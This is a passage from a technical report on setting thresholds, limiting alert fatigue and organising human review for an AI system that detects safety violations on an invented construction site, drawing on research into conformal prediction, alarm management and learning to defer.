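The most direct repair is to reweight the past violations. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the site knows how conditions have changed, it can weight each past violation by how common its conditions are now relative to before. Suppose 20 of the 200 violations (10%) happened at night, and a change of shifts raises that share to 60%. Each night violation then gets a weight of 6, and each day violation a weight of 0.44.

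Reweighting weakens the miss limit that the sample can support. With equal weights, 200 violations can support a limit as strict as 0.5%, but for a new night case the reweighted sample supports nothing below 6/206, or 2.9%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger samples. The site also has to know what changed. It can read the time from a clock, but it can't reweight for a hood that appears nowhere in its records. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes that data collected over time usually lack the information such corrections need.

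Other methods adjust the threshold continuously. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes one that changes its working error level as results arrive, and cites other work showing that the ordinary method stays valid for many dependent sequences with a small penalty. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but people at a worksite rarely learn about a violation the system missed, so continuous adjustment there would need a steady supply of randomly sampled labels.

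For a newly installed camera, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines cases from many earlier groups with the first few observations from a new group. Other recent guarantees do not solve this problem. For example, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) does not claim robustness to changed conditions and includes them only as a stress test.

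In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) measured how far coverage can fall when conditions change. An older vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 300 questions about short videos. Requiring high confidence cut its error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, with coverage of 63.7%. Ortiz then gave the model 6 frames per video instead of up to 18. At the same threshold, the error rate was still about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%.

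Ortiz treats this as a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 with only a third of the evidence. But a steady error rate with more deferred cases is close to what a site would want. The small drop in confidence may not be enough when the missing frames matter more, and 300 questions are too few to settle that.

### One threshold or many

Setting a separate threshold for each group makes the guarantee hold for every group, not just on average over the site, but leaves fewer records for setting each threshold. The table assumes 200 independent hard-hat violations, spread evenly across the groups, and a 10% limit.

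| Separate threshold for | Violations in each group | $k$ | Strictest possible limit | Plausible true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 200 | 20 | 0.5% | 6–14% |
| Each of four groups of similar cameras | 50 | 5 | 2% | 3–19% |
| Each of ten cameras | 20 | 2 | 5% | 1–25% |
| Each camera by day, dusk and night | 6 or 7 | 0 | 13–14% | No threshold possible |

If the site set a separate threshold for every camera and time of day, it would have to flag or defer everything. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they set separate thresholds for patients with and without the event. Fewer patients with the event went home without review, but only because nearly all patients were sent back for review.

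Each rule needs its own threshold, even when records are scarce. If the log held 190 hard-hat violations and 10 people behind forklifts, a shared threshold could miss all 10 forklift cases and still meet its limit. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that a single threshold systematically fails hard and rare categories, and reports that in one large collection of plant photographs, the median species has only three examples left for setting a threshold.

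*pintervals* (2026) describes a method that pools groups whose past scores have similar distributions, so the guarantee applies to each pool. On the invented site, the four gate cameras might form one pool and the distant yard cameras another. Grouping by similar scores is safer than grouping by location, since one of two neighbouring cameras may face the sun while the other faces away. But 20 violations per camera are too few to be sure which distributions are alike. Error rates can also still differ between groups of workers within a pool.

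A limit on misses suits warnings, but for entries on a personal file the site needs a limit on false accusations. Based on its costs, the site allowed an entry without review only above a probability of 0.985, so at most 1.5% of such entries should be wrong. With the error bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, and a threshold fixed beforehand, the site would need 199 checked cases above that threshold with no errors to be 95% sure of this. With one error, it would need 315. A reviewer on the invented site already checks every proposed entry, so the site can collect these cases without extra work.

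## Keep alerts few enough that people respond

An alert protects a worker only if someone acts on it. The supervisor at the invented site gets 244 alerts a shift, 199 of them false. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer violations would raise both numbers. People who get that many alerts tend to answer them late, selectively or not at all, so a detector that finds more violations can leave workers less safe.

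### How false alarms change behaviour

Researchers call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in 1984. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings that draws on Breznitz, explains that people who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. After a single false alarm, people usually respond to the next warning as before if they learn why the alarm was false. But people have taken less action over time on hazards with a high share of false alarms. The supervisor at the invented site gets about 25 false alarms an hour, too many to explain one by one.

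*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding hand-eye task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered all or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same research, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often and how fast students responded, but only modestly.

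If the invented site's supervisor matched in this way, they would answer about 45 of the 244 alerts, because the detector's precision is 18%. Only about 8 of the shift's 50 violations would get a response, unless the supervisor could tell which alerts were real. The detector's recall is 90%, but the detector and supervisor together would have a recall of about 17%. A stricter threshold could then protect more people. If the detector caught only 30 violations and raised 30 false alarms at that threshold, a matching supervisor would answer half of the alerts and respond to about 15 violations.

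Matching is a poor strategy for a supervisor who can't tell the alerts apart. Given the site's costs, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 10%, so the supervisor should answer every alert if there is time.

People can check the evidence behind an alarm before deciding whether to respond. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies, mostly from laboratories, in which people handled alarms while doing another task. For every 10-percentage-point increase in precision, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often and checked about 5 points less often, though the second figure comes from only three articles. Checking is sensible when precision is low, and attaching a clip to each alert makes it quicker, but it still takes time.

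The hospital evidence is more worrying but less exact. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false. In one of the studies, 93% of nurses said fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites work by Bonafide and colleagues showing that only 10–20% of clinical alarms need any intervention, about the same as the invented site's precision. It also reports 98 serious alarm-related events in a US database between 2009 and 2012, 80 of which ended in death.

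Those figures don't show how much of the harm came from fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common way of measuring alarm fatigue. Only six studies used observation or direct measurement. Laboratory studies measure responses directly, but their participants are usually students who face the alarms for about an hour, with no lives at risk. Both kinds of evidence show an effect in the same direction, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its size on a building site.

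### How many alerts one person can handle

Control rooms in refineries and chemical plants have numerical limits for alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes the best-known limits, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published in 1999. EEMUA's goal is less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running. It considers two in ten minutes manageable and five probably excessive. In a survey of 37 operator consoles, the average was 2.3 alarms every ten minutes and the median was 1.77, so at least 19 consoles were well above the goal.

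The invented site's 244 alerts in 8 hours come to about five every ten minutes. If the supervisor needs two minutes to walk over and talk to the worker, answering them all would take 488 minutes, which is longer than the 480-minute shift. EEMUA's goal would allow fewer than 48 alerts. The system sends 45 correct ones, which leaves room for two false alarms instead of 199. Improving the detector is unlikely to reduce false alarms that much, so the site also has to change which detections become alerts and who receives them. Even 47 alerts may be too many, because a site supervisor has more work away from a screen than a console operator does.

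Alarm limits got much more attention in Britain after an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales on 24 July 1994. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former inspector for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, describes how a lightning strike upset the plant and alarms then arrived faster than one every two or three seconds for several hours. Amid the alarms, the operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, which left each of them less than five seconds per alarm. Repairs cost about £48 million.

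The operators also could not easily find the alarms that mattered. The system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many only gave information. HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on anyone responding to an alarm.

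Experiments suggest that skilled people can cope with more alarms than EEMUA's limits allow, at least briefly. Researchers at Louisiana State University had students handle alarms on a pipeline simulator for ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that response times were no slower with ten alarms than with one, but were slower with 20. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then worked for an hour at higher rates. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at 30. At the higher rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds on average, so a queue formed.

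These results are an upper limit, since the participants had little to do except handle alarms. They also don't show how a month of false alarms affects someone's trust. Logs from real workplaces are more useful for that.

*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) draws on questionnaires from 65 officers on 15 ships and more than 40 million logged events from 11 of them. A control-room standard recommends at most ten alarms in any ten minutes. No ship met it, and the ships' worst ten-minute periods ranged from 21 alarms to 4,691. During one quiet night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, the researchers counted 163 alarms on the bridge, while the officers estimated 50 to 70. A site that wants to know its alert load should therefore count alerts rather than ask the supervisor.

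### Whether volume or false alarms do the damage

Michels and colleagues conclude that too many true alarms can cause fatigue, just as too many false ones can. If that is right, even a precise system can overwhelm people, and a site needs to know whether it has too many true alarms or too many false ones before choosing a remedy.

The minimum accuracy that vendors and researchers often cite for automated aids comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007). They compared people working with and without imperfect aids in 16 studies, and concluded that aids that were right less than about 70% of the time (plausible range 63% to 77%) tended to make performance worse. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US aviation regulator with 12 studies and a finer measure of benefit. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a much wider range of 39% to 72%.

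Only two of those 12 studies, both by the same research group, found harm from an aid. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a minimum. So neither 65% nor 70% is a safe minimum for workplace alerts.

The percentage is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including the times it correctly stays silent, so it also differs from precision. By that measure the invented site's detector is 98% reliable, because it correctly passes 9,751 harmless checks. Without those checks, the figure falls to 18%. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close. The tool exceeded the 65% mark when they counted every correct silence and fell short when they counted none.

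Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's precision and how much it helped. In one laboratory study in their data, students searched images much better with an aid than without it, even though only 23% of its alerts were right. By contrast, students in the study by Bliss and colleagues answered fewer alarms when fewer were true. The results probably differ because of how much effort a response takes. Someone searching an image can check a marked spot in a moment, whereas a supervisor has to stop work and cross a yard.

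Low precision therefore does the most damage when each check is slow. At the invented site, false alarms take up about 400 of the 488 minutes the supervisor would need, so low precision is the larger problem. Without false alarms, the supervisor would still get an alert about every 11 minutes, close to EEMUA's limit. If the site doubled in size under one supervisor, even a detector with no false alarms would exceed that limit.

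### When a miss can kill

Safety engineers often deliberately accept false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe this as the fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low so the system misses as little as possible. Mackie compares a warning with fire insurance, which isn't wasted if the house never burns down.

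Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 study of cockpit warnings, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved performance. But the invented site has 40 false alarms for every miss, so the study is weak evidence for what would happen there.

The fail-safe argument also assumes that people keep responding. Suppose the site's forklift alarm sounds five times a shift, but someone is in danger only once in ten shifts. One alarm in 50 is then real, and people who respond only as often as alarms are real will ignore nearly all of them. By HSE's reasoning, the alarm can't be the main protection. The forklift should slow or stop by itself, or a barrier should keep people out.

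A false forklift alarm is tolerable if checking it takes a worker only a second. The alarm should sound different from the hard-hat alerts so that the worker knows which danger it means. Fallon (2004), in the master's thesis *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that spoken alarms reduced the cry-wolf effect when people perceived them as urgent. That benefit will probably fade if the site uses the same urgent voice for minor problems such as missing gloves.

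### Cutting alerts, and what each method can hide

A simple starting test, from HSE guidance, is whether each alarm is useful to the person receiving it and has a defined response. If nobody can say what the supervisor should do about a particular detection, it should go in a log instead of triggering an alarm. The site can apply this test before buying more software.

The next step is to group repeated alerts, because a few sources often produce much of the load. On the 11 ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up between 12% and 90% of the total, while the recommended maximum is 5%. On one cruise ship, the spa pool's treatment plant alone caused about 97,000 alarms in a year, and an engineer described operators taking turns to mute them. At the invented site, one worker crossing the bay without a hat might trigger three alerts from two cameras, when a single alert with a count would be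 enough. If the repeats are false, the site should fix the camera instead of grouping them.

Grouping alerts hides a second event that looks like the first. The construction pipeline in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* records each type of violation once per worker per shift. If a worker has no hard hat in a covered walkway at nine and none under a crane at three, the pipeline records only the first event. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found a similar fault on ships, where an alarm that the crew had silenced without acknowledging it did not sound again when the reading crossed the limit a second time. A group should therefore close after a few minutes, and a new one should always open when the worker moves somewhere more dangerous.

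Priority levels help people choose among alerts that arrive together. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a study in which seven alarms came up at once and a skilled operator never seemed to use more than four, and often only one. The Louisiana experiments with professionals used the mix that industry guidance suggests, with 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. As the alarm rate rose, operators kept up with the high and medium alarms by spending less time on the low ones.

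Real violations with low priority wait longest, and the site has to accept that when it assigns priority levels. It should assign them by danger rather than confidence score, because a missing hard hat detected at 0.50 under the crane matters more than one detected at 0.95 in the canteen corridor. Of 40 alerts a shift, the suggested mix would make two high priority, and a manager who wants to add a third should have to say which of the other two matters less.

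A quiet period blocks further alerts for a set time after one has sounded. This limits the number of alerts but can hide other people's violations. If the whole site went quiet for ten minutes after every alert, false alarms would trigger more than four in five of the quiet periods. A quiet period is safer when it covers only one camera and one rule, and it should never cover the crane or the forklifts. Another option is a delay before an alert, which gives a brief problem time to end. Shah and Senapati recommend such delays for non-critical hospital alarms, but warn that overly cautious settings can leave real emergencies without an alarm.

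Context rules remove alerts that can't matter. Bråberg and colleagues cite evidence that alarms from empty rooms or disconnected patients can cut nurses' response rates by up to half. At the invented site, the equivalent is a hard-hat alert for someone in the canteen or the closed cab of a lorry. Such rules go wrong when they stay in force after the context changes, such as when the driver climbs out, or when a permit expires at noon but the system treats the worker as authorised until evening. Each rule therefore needs an end time or a live signal, such as the cab door sensor.

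A digest collects cases that can wait into one message, perhaps at the end of the shift. It suits a worn-out vest or a walkway where people often take off their hats, but it comes too late to help someone who is in danger now. It can also become a list of suspects. The construction pipeline reports on each worker and highlights those with repeated violations, whereas the invented site's digest lists places and times without names.

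### Checking each detection more than once

A second automated check can remove false alarms before anyone sees them. The construction pipeline starts with a detector that reports anything scoring at least 0.15, so that it misses little. A vision-language model then reviews the footage in three passes. In the first, a prompt tells the model to act as a site inspector, and it sees only the raw video. In the second, it acts as a senior safety officer and sees the video with the detector's boxes and scores, but not the first pass's notes. In the third, it compares both sets of notes with the detector's data, without the video, and writes the findings.

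Fixed rules settle most disagreements between the detector and the two passes. If all three agree, the system flags the violation with high confidence. If only the detector reports a violation, the system keeps it with a note when its score is at least 0.70 and discards it when the score is below 0.40. The rules don't cover scores in between, where a system could abstain or defer. The system also flags a violation that either pass clearly identifies but the detector misses, since detectors often overlook behaviour such as phone use.

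Sriram, Mokaria and Singh compared their three-pass pipeline with a single pass by the same model on 12 videos of about half an hour each. All three researchers judged every flag, and by their count the pipeline had about 12% higher precision. The largest gains were on gloves and eye protection, which are hard to confirm from one frame. But they were judging their own system, they knew where each flag came from, and they had used the same videos to develop the pipeline. They call the review informal and say that a proper test needs independent judges and new footage.

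They also give no precision figures for either version, so the 12% could be percentage points or a relative increase. Assuming recall didn't change, if the invented site's precision rose by 12 percentage points, from 18% to 30%, the supervisor would get about 148 alerts a shift. If it rose by 12% of its current value, to 21%, there would be about 217, and both totals are well above 48.

The review also judged only the flags that the system produced, so it can reveal false alarms but not real violations that the extra passes discarded. Because all three passes use the same model, none of them may catch an error that the model makes every time, like InternVL's error near excavators in Zhou's study. The pipeline runs after the shift has ended, so it can improve a report but can't warn anyone in time. A live second check would need to be faster and would ideally use different evidence, such as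 another camera angle or a distance sensor.

### Combining the methods

The table shows how the invented site might reduce its 244 alerts. The effect of each step is invented too, and a real site would have to measure it.

| After this step | Alerts per shift | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 244 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Context rules for cabs and canteen | 184 | 44 | 140 | 24% |
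| Second automated check | 110 | 40 | 70 | 36% |
| Grouping, two flags per event | 55 | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| Digest for the covered walkway | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The supervisor now gets an alert about every 16 minutes and needs an hour to answer them all. But the first two steps also removed five real violations, so the system misses 10 of the 50 instead of 5, and eight real events wait until the end of the shift. If the supervisor answers all 30 alerts, 24 of the original violations get an immediate response, compared with about 8 when a matching supervisor faced 244 alerts. The site doesn't apply the context rules or the second check to detections under the crane, because removing a real violation there could be fatal.

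Supervisors also respond better when they know how often alerts are real. Schuler describes an experiment in which 48 doctors had to work out what a positive test result meant. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts. The site's screen should therefore say that about 40 of every 100 alerts are real, and the site should update the number as it changes.

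Feedback on individual alerts also helps. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products in a simulated quality check with an automated aid. Students whose aid performed better than they did underused it, but they used it more and got better results when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Feedback didn't stop other students from relying on an aid that performed worse than they did, so it can't make up for a poor detector.

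Instruction alone seems to achieve less. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a before-and-after study in intensive care, found that nurses dealt effectively with 46.9% of alarms once they had a manual, up from 38.9%. For more than half of the alarms, they still responded late, muted the speaker or did not respond at all.

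## Organise human review of the uncertain cases

Some cases still need a person's judgement after a site has reduced its alerts. Reviewers have limited time, they tire, and the way software presents a case can push them towards the wrong answer. A site has to choose the cases worth their time, then organise the work so that their answers add information to the model's.

### Sending cases where the person does better

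Chow's rule defers a case when the model is unsure enough, and it treats every review as equally good. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue that the choice should also depend on how well the reviewer judges such cases. For example, a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment should normally pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even though it is uncertain. They call this approach learning to defer, because the system learns from the reviewer's past decisions as well as from the true answers.

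Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers case $x$ and 0 if it decides the case itself. The system tries to minimise the average of

$$(1-r(x))\cdot \text{cost of the model's answer} \;+\; r(x)\cdot \text{cost of the person's answer}$$

where the person's cost can include the time the review takes. Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's cost is the same for every $x$. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the best rule, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, is to defer when

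$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the model's best answer.

On the invented site, this rule can send the reviewer the case that the model is more confident about. Suppose the model is 60% sure that a worker at dusk is bareheaded, and a reviewer who watches the same dark clip is right 55% of the time. Sending the reviewer that clip gains nothing, and the site needs better lighting. Now suppose the model is 90% sure that a technician inside a barrier is breaking a rule, but a reviewer with the permit log is right 98% of the time. The reviewer should get that case because the log makes their judgement more reliable than the model's.

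A site could train its violation detector together with the rule for deferring cases to a reviewer. This can work better than training one model to detect violations and another to predict when the reviewer is right, then comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which the person handles one group of cases perfectly and the model is too simple to fit both groups. The model fits neither group when it is trained on all the cases, but when it is trained together with the deferral rule, it leaves the first group to the person and learns the second well.

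Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training makes the model worst on the cases it would normally hand to reviewers, which it must decide itself when they are away. This objection seems decisive for a worksite, where the reviewer may be off sick, so the site should train its detector on every kind of case.

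It is harder to know when reviewers are right. The method Alves and colleagues propose needs only one person's answer per case, but it learned from about 2,900 answers per reviewer. A reviewer handling 90 cases a shift would take about 32 shifts to give that many, and someone else would have to establish the true answers. A small site can start with a simple table of how often reviewers are right for each camera and each source of doubt.

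### Choosing 90 cases out of 244

Reviewing all 244 of the invented site's flagged cases at two minutes each would take 8.1 hours. The site's one reviewer has three hours, enough for 90 cases.

The obvious choice is the 90 cases with probabilities closest to 50%. The site's cost table shows why that is a poor choice, given a reviewer who misses 10% of real violations and upholds 5% of false ones. Suppose the 244 cases fall into four groups once the site has calibrated the scores:

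| Cases | Probability of a violation | Cheapest cost without review | Cost with review | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.50 | 5.00 (flag) | 7.75 | −2.75 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 8.00 (flag) | 5.20 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.00 (flag or pass) | 4.35 | 4.65 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 5.40 (pass) | 4.01 | 1.39 |

If the reviewer has time for 90 cases, choosing those nearest 50% means reviewing 44 from the first row and 46 from the second, which saves about 8 units in total. Choosing 90 cases from the third row saves about 419. A probability of 0.50 is above the upper threshold for deferring a warning, so reviewing those cases adds to the cost. At 0.10, flagging and passing have the same cost, so the reviewer's answer is most useful. Even with a perfect reviewer, the first choice would save 318 units and the second 540.

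Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that if a person can take only a fixed share of the cases, they should get the ones where their advantage over the model is largest, even if they would do better than the model on all of them. The site can apply this by setting a minimum saving that a case must offer to be reviewed, and raising it until the cases fit the time available. With 90 review places the minimum is 4.65, and with 150 it falls to 2.80. Even with unlimited time, only 200 of the 244 cases would be worth reviewing before a warning.

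The saving also depends on what the reviewer can see. If the reviewer misses half of the real violations in dark clips, reviewing a dark clip at 0.10 saves only 1.05, so a clear clip at 0.20 should be reviewed first.

Entries on a worker's personal file need a separate calculation because a false entry costs 200. The 44 cases that need no review before a warning all need review before an entry, but that review can wait until the worker has gone home.

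### Reviewers with limits

Early work on learning to defer mostly assumed a single reviewer whose skill never changes and who is always available. Several recent methods drop some of these assumptions, but nearly all the evidence comes from simulated reviewers.

Alves and colleagues gave each reviewer a workload limit. Their test used a million computer-generated bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, and nine simulated fraud analysts with different strengths. A solver assigned cases in batches, instead of sending each case to the best analyst until that analyst reached the limit. This lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The method beat an earlier one in five of six scenarios, but did no better than random assignment in the sixth. A site can use batches for file entries, which can wait, but not for live warnings.

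The researchers also point out that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst is unfair to that analyst, because their error rate goes up and a manager who compares error rates will think less of them. The researchers suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging people on those.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases it has passed to a human reviewer and passes on fewer as the reviewer tires. The study used simulated reviewers, who improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse with every case they handle, and recover overnight. In tests on four sets of images, the system's accuracy, averaged over different shares of cases passed to the reviewer, was about 3 points higher than the best rival method's on one set and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on the others.

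No reviewers took part, but one test used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The invented site's reviewer handles almost as many cases. If their miss rate rose from 10% to 22%, a review at 0.10 would still save 3.57 units, but one at 0.20 would save only 0.64. The site therefore splits the reviewer's three hours into two sessions and puts the most valuable cases first in each.

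A reviewer's skill can also change in ways that no standard curve describes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper's method predicts a reviewer's current accuracy from the time and from recent right and wrong answers. One test replayed 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled everyday pictures. The method improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over one that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The people had given their answers years earlier, so the test doesn't show how anyone would respond to a system that changed their workload.

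Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these accuracy records to monitor the reviewers, which is a real risk on a site that already monitors its workers. The invented site uses the records only to plan review work, and managers cannot see which reviewer each record belongs to.

### Queues

A reviewer who is busy every minute will have a long queue. If cases arrive at random, each takes $t$ minutes, and the reviewer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

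$$\frac{\rho\, t}{2(1-\rho)}$$

If each review takes two minutes, the reviewer can handle at most 30 cases an hour. The average wait is 2 minutes at 20 cases an hour, 5 minutes at 25 and 14 minutes at 28. After 14 minutes the worker has probably left the loading bay, so a warning is useless.

The invented site therefore sends the reviewer at most 20 live cases an hour, or 60 over the three hours. The other 30 places go to possible file entries, which can wait until the reviewer has time between live cases.

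Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule that adapts to the length of the review queue. The system defers a case when the expected loss from the model's error is greater than the loss from a review, including the delay it causes for later cases. The longer the queue, the more likely a model error must be before the system defers the case. On the invented site, the system might send an idle reviewer any live case with a positive saving, but only those that save more than 4 units when five cases are waiting.

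Their system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, using only the cases it defers. If early results overstate the model's reliability on some group of cases, the system stops deferring them and never corrects the estimate. To prevent this, it assumes the model is less reliable than it appears until enough reviews have come in. They tested this on simulated data and on language models' answers to mathematics and medical questions. The tests involved no people and assumed that experts are always right. The rule for queues still seems sound, but a site whose reviewers make mistakes would also have to account for the harm those mistakes cause.

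### When most of the cases look the same

Choosing cases well creates a problem for the reviewer, because most of the chosen cases may be harmless. Each of the 60 live cases on the invented site has a 10% probability of being a violation, so about 54 are harmless and 6 are violations.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested the effect of such a mix on 226 people recruited online. Each person sorted 150 pictures of galaxies that a deferral method had passed on into smooth and not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the pictures for one group, 50% for another and 10% for a third. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the group that rarely saw one. The group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse on the type it saw most.

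The researchers suspect that people distrust a long run of identical answers, and that after several "smooth" verdicts in a row they start to think the next one must be different. The more familiar finding, from airport screening and mammography, is the opposite error of missing whatever is rare. On a worksite, the first error would lead a reviewer to uphold false alarms, and the second would lead them to overlook real violations. The participants were classifying galaxies and were not told what mix to expect, so the size of the effect on a site is unknown.

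Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of real violations and false alarms may be uneven. The invented site's screen therefore shows that about one in ten live cases is real. Each session also includes a few old cases with known answers, about half of them violations, to check whether the reviewer is starting to miss violations or confirm false alarms. These cases take up review time, so five per session is probably enough.

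### Relying on the model too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same people can do both. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while an aid recommended which way to turn. In the first experiment, the aid was right 87.5% of the time, and the 72 students followed 72% of its correct recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. In the second, the aid was right 75% of the time, and the 56 students followed 75% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones.

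If the invented site's reviewer accepted wrong flags as often as the second group accepted wrong advice, they would uphold about 31 of the 54 harmless live cases instead of about 3. The true figure is probably much lower, because the students had only seconds to act and a reviewer has two minutes.

Half of the second group also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. This made no detectable difference to how often people followed the advice, which was 75% of the time with the scores and 72% without them. The scores may have been too uninformative to help. The aid showed 65–69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was right 59% of the time, and 75–80% on the easiest, where it was always right. A site shouldn't expect a confidence score to correct its reviewers' judgement, particularly if nobody has calibrated the score.

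Explaining the aid may have had more effect. In the first experiment, the aid took the rules of navigation into account, and the students knew this. When it correctly advised them to turn left, against the usual rule, they followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. But the aid's calculations had also changed, and the students were different people, so the explanation may not have caused the increase.

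The old cases with known answers measure reviewers' reliance on the system directly, if the site includes some where the model was wrong. Asking reviewers whether they trust the system is a poor measure. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and following the advice was only 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the differences between students in following the advice.

### Showing the verdict first, later or never

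Reviewers who see the model's verdict first can work faster, but their answers are no longer independent. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which showing people the model's prediction on deferred cases pulled their answers towards it. Giving up independence for speed is particularly bad in deferred cases, because the system sent them to a person when its own answer wasn't good enough. The word "flag" would also mislead the reviewer about a live case that has a nine in ten chance of being harmless.

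Never showing reviewers the model's verdict protects their independence but can hide useful information. For example, the model may have detected a bare head in a single frame that the reviewer overlooks. Reviewers can also partly infer the verdict, since they know that only suspicious cases reach them.

In the third option, the reviewer records an answer, sees the model's verdict, and then keeps or changes the answer. The site logs both answers, so it can count how often the verdict corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. But people may stick to their first answer, and the extra step takes time. If it added 30 seconds to every case, the reviewer would get through 72 cases instead of 90.

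The invented site shows the verdict after the reviewer answers, and only when the two differ. Live warnings skip this step because time matters more. Pharmer and colleagues always showed the advice at the same point, so their results can't settle which timing is better. The site should compare the two arrangements on its own cases for a few weeks.

The system could also show several candidate answers instead of one. Conformal prediction can produce a list that contains the correct answer in at least, say, 90% of cases. For a hard-hat case, the list might be "no helmet" and "head not visible", so the reviewer knows to look for another camera angle and isn't steered towards either answer. For a yes-or-no question, a list with both answers shows only that the model is unsure. The list also omits the correct answer in up to 10% of cases, and a reviewer who chooses only from the list would get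 those wrong. The site uses lists only for rules with three or more possible outcomes, shows them after the reviewer's first answer, and lets the reviewer choose an answer that isn't on the list.

### The review procedure

The reviewer on the invented site sees the clip with ten seconds before and after the detection, any other camera view of the same spot, the written rule, the permit log, and the site's past rulings on borderline cases such as pushed-back hats. The screen doesn't show the worker's name, earlier flags or the score, because a reviewer who knows that a worker has been flagged before will tend to find another violation.

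There are three possible answers: "violation", "no violation" and "cannot tell". Without the third, reviewers have to guess. If 100 unclear cases contained 10 real violations and the reviewer in effect tossed a coin, they would uphold about 45 false ones. A reviewer who chooses "cannot tell" also gives the reason, which determines what happens next:

- If something blocked the view, the case goes to whoever maintains the cameras.
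- If the rule is unclear, the safety committee decides it for all such cases.
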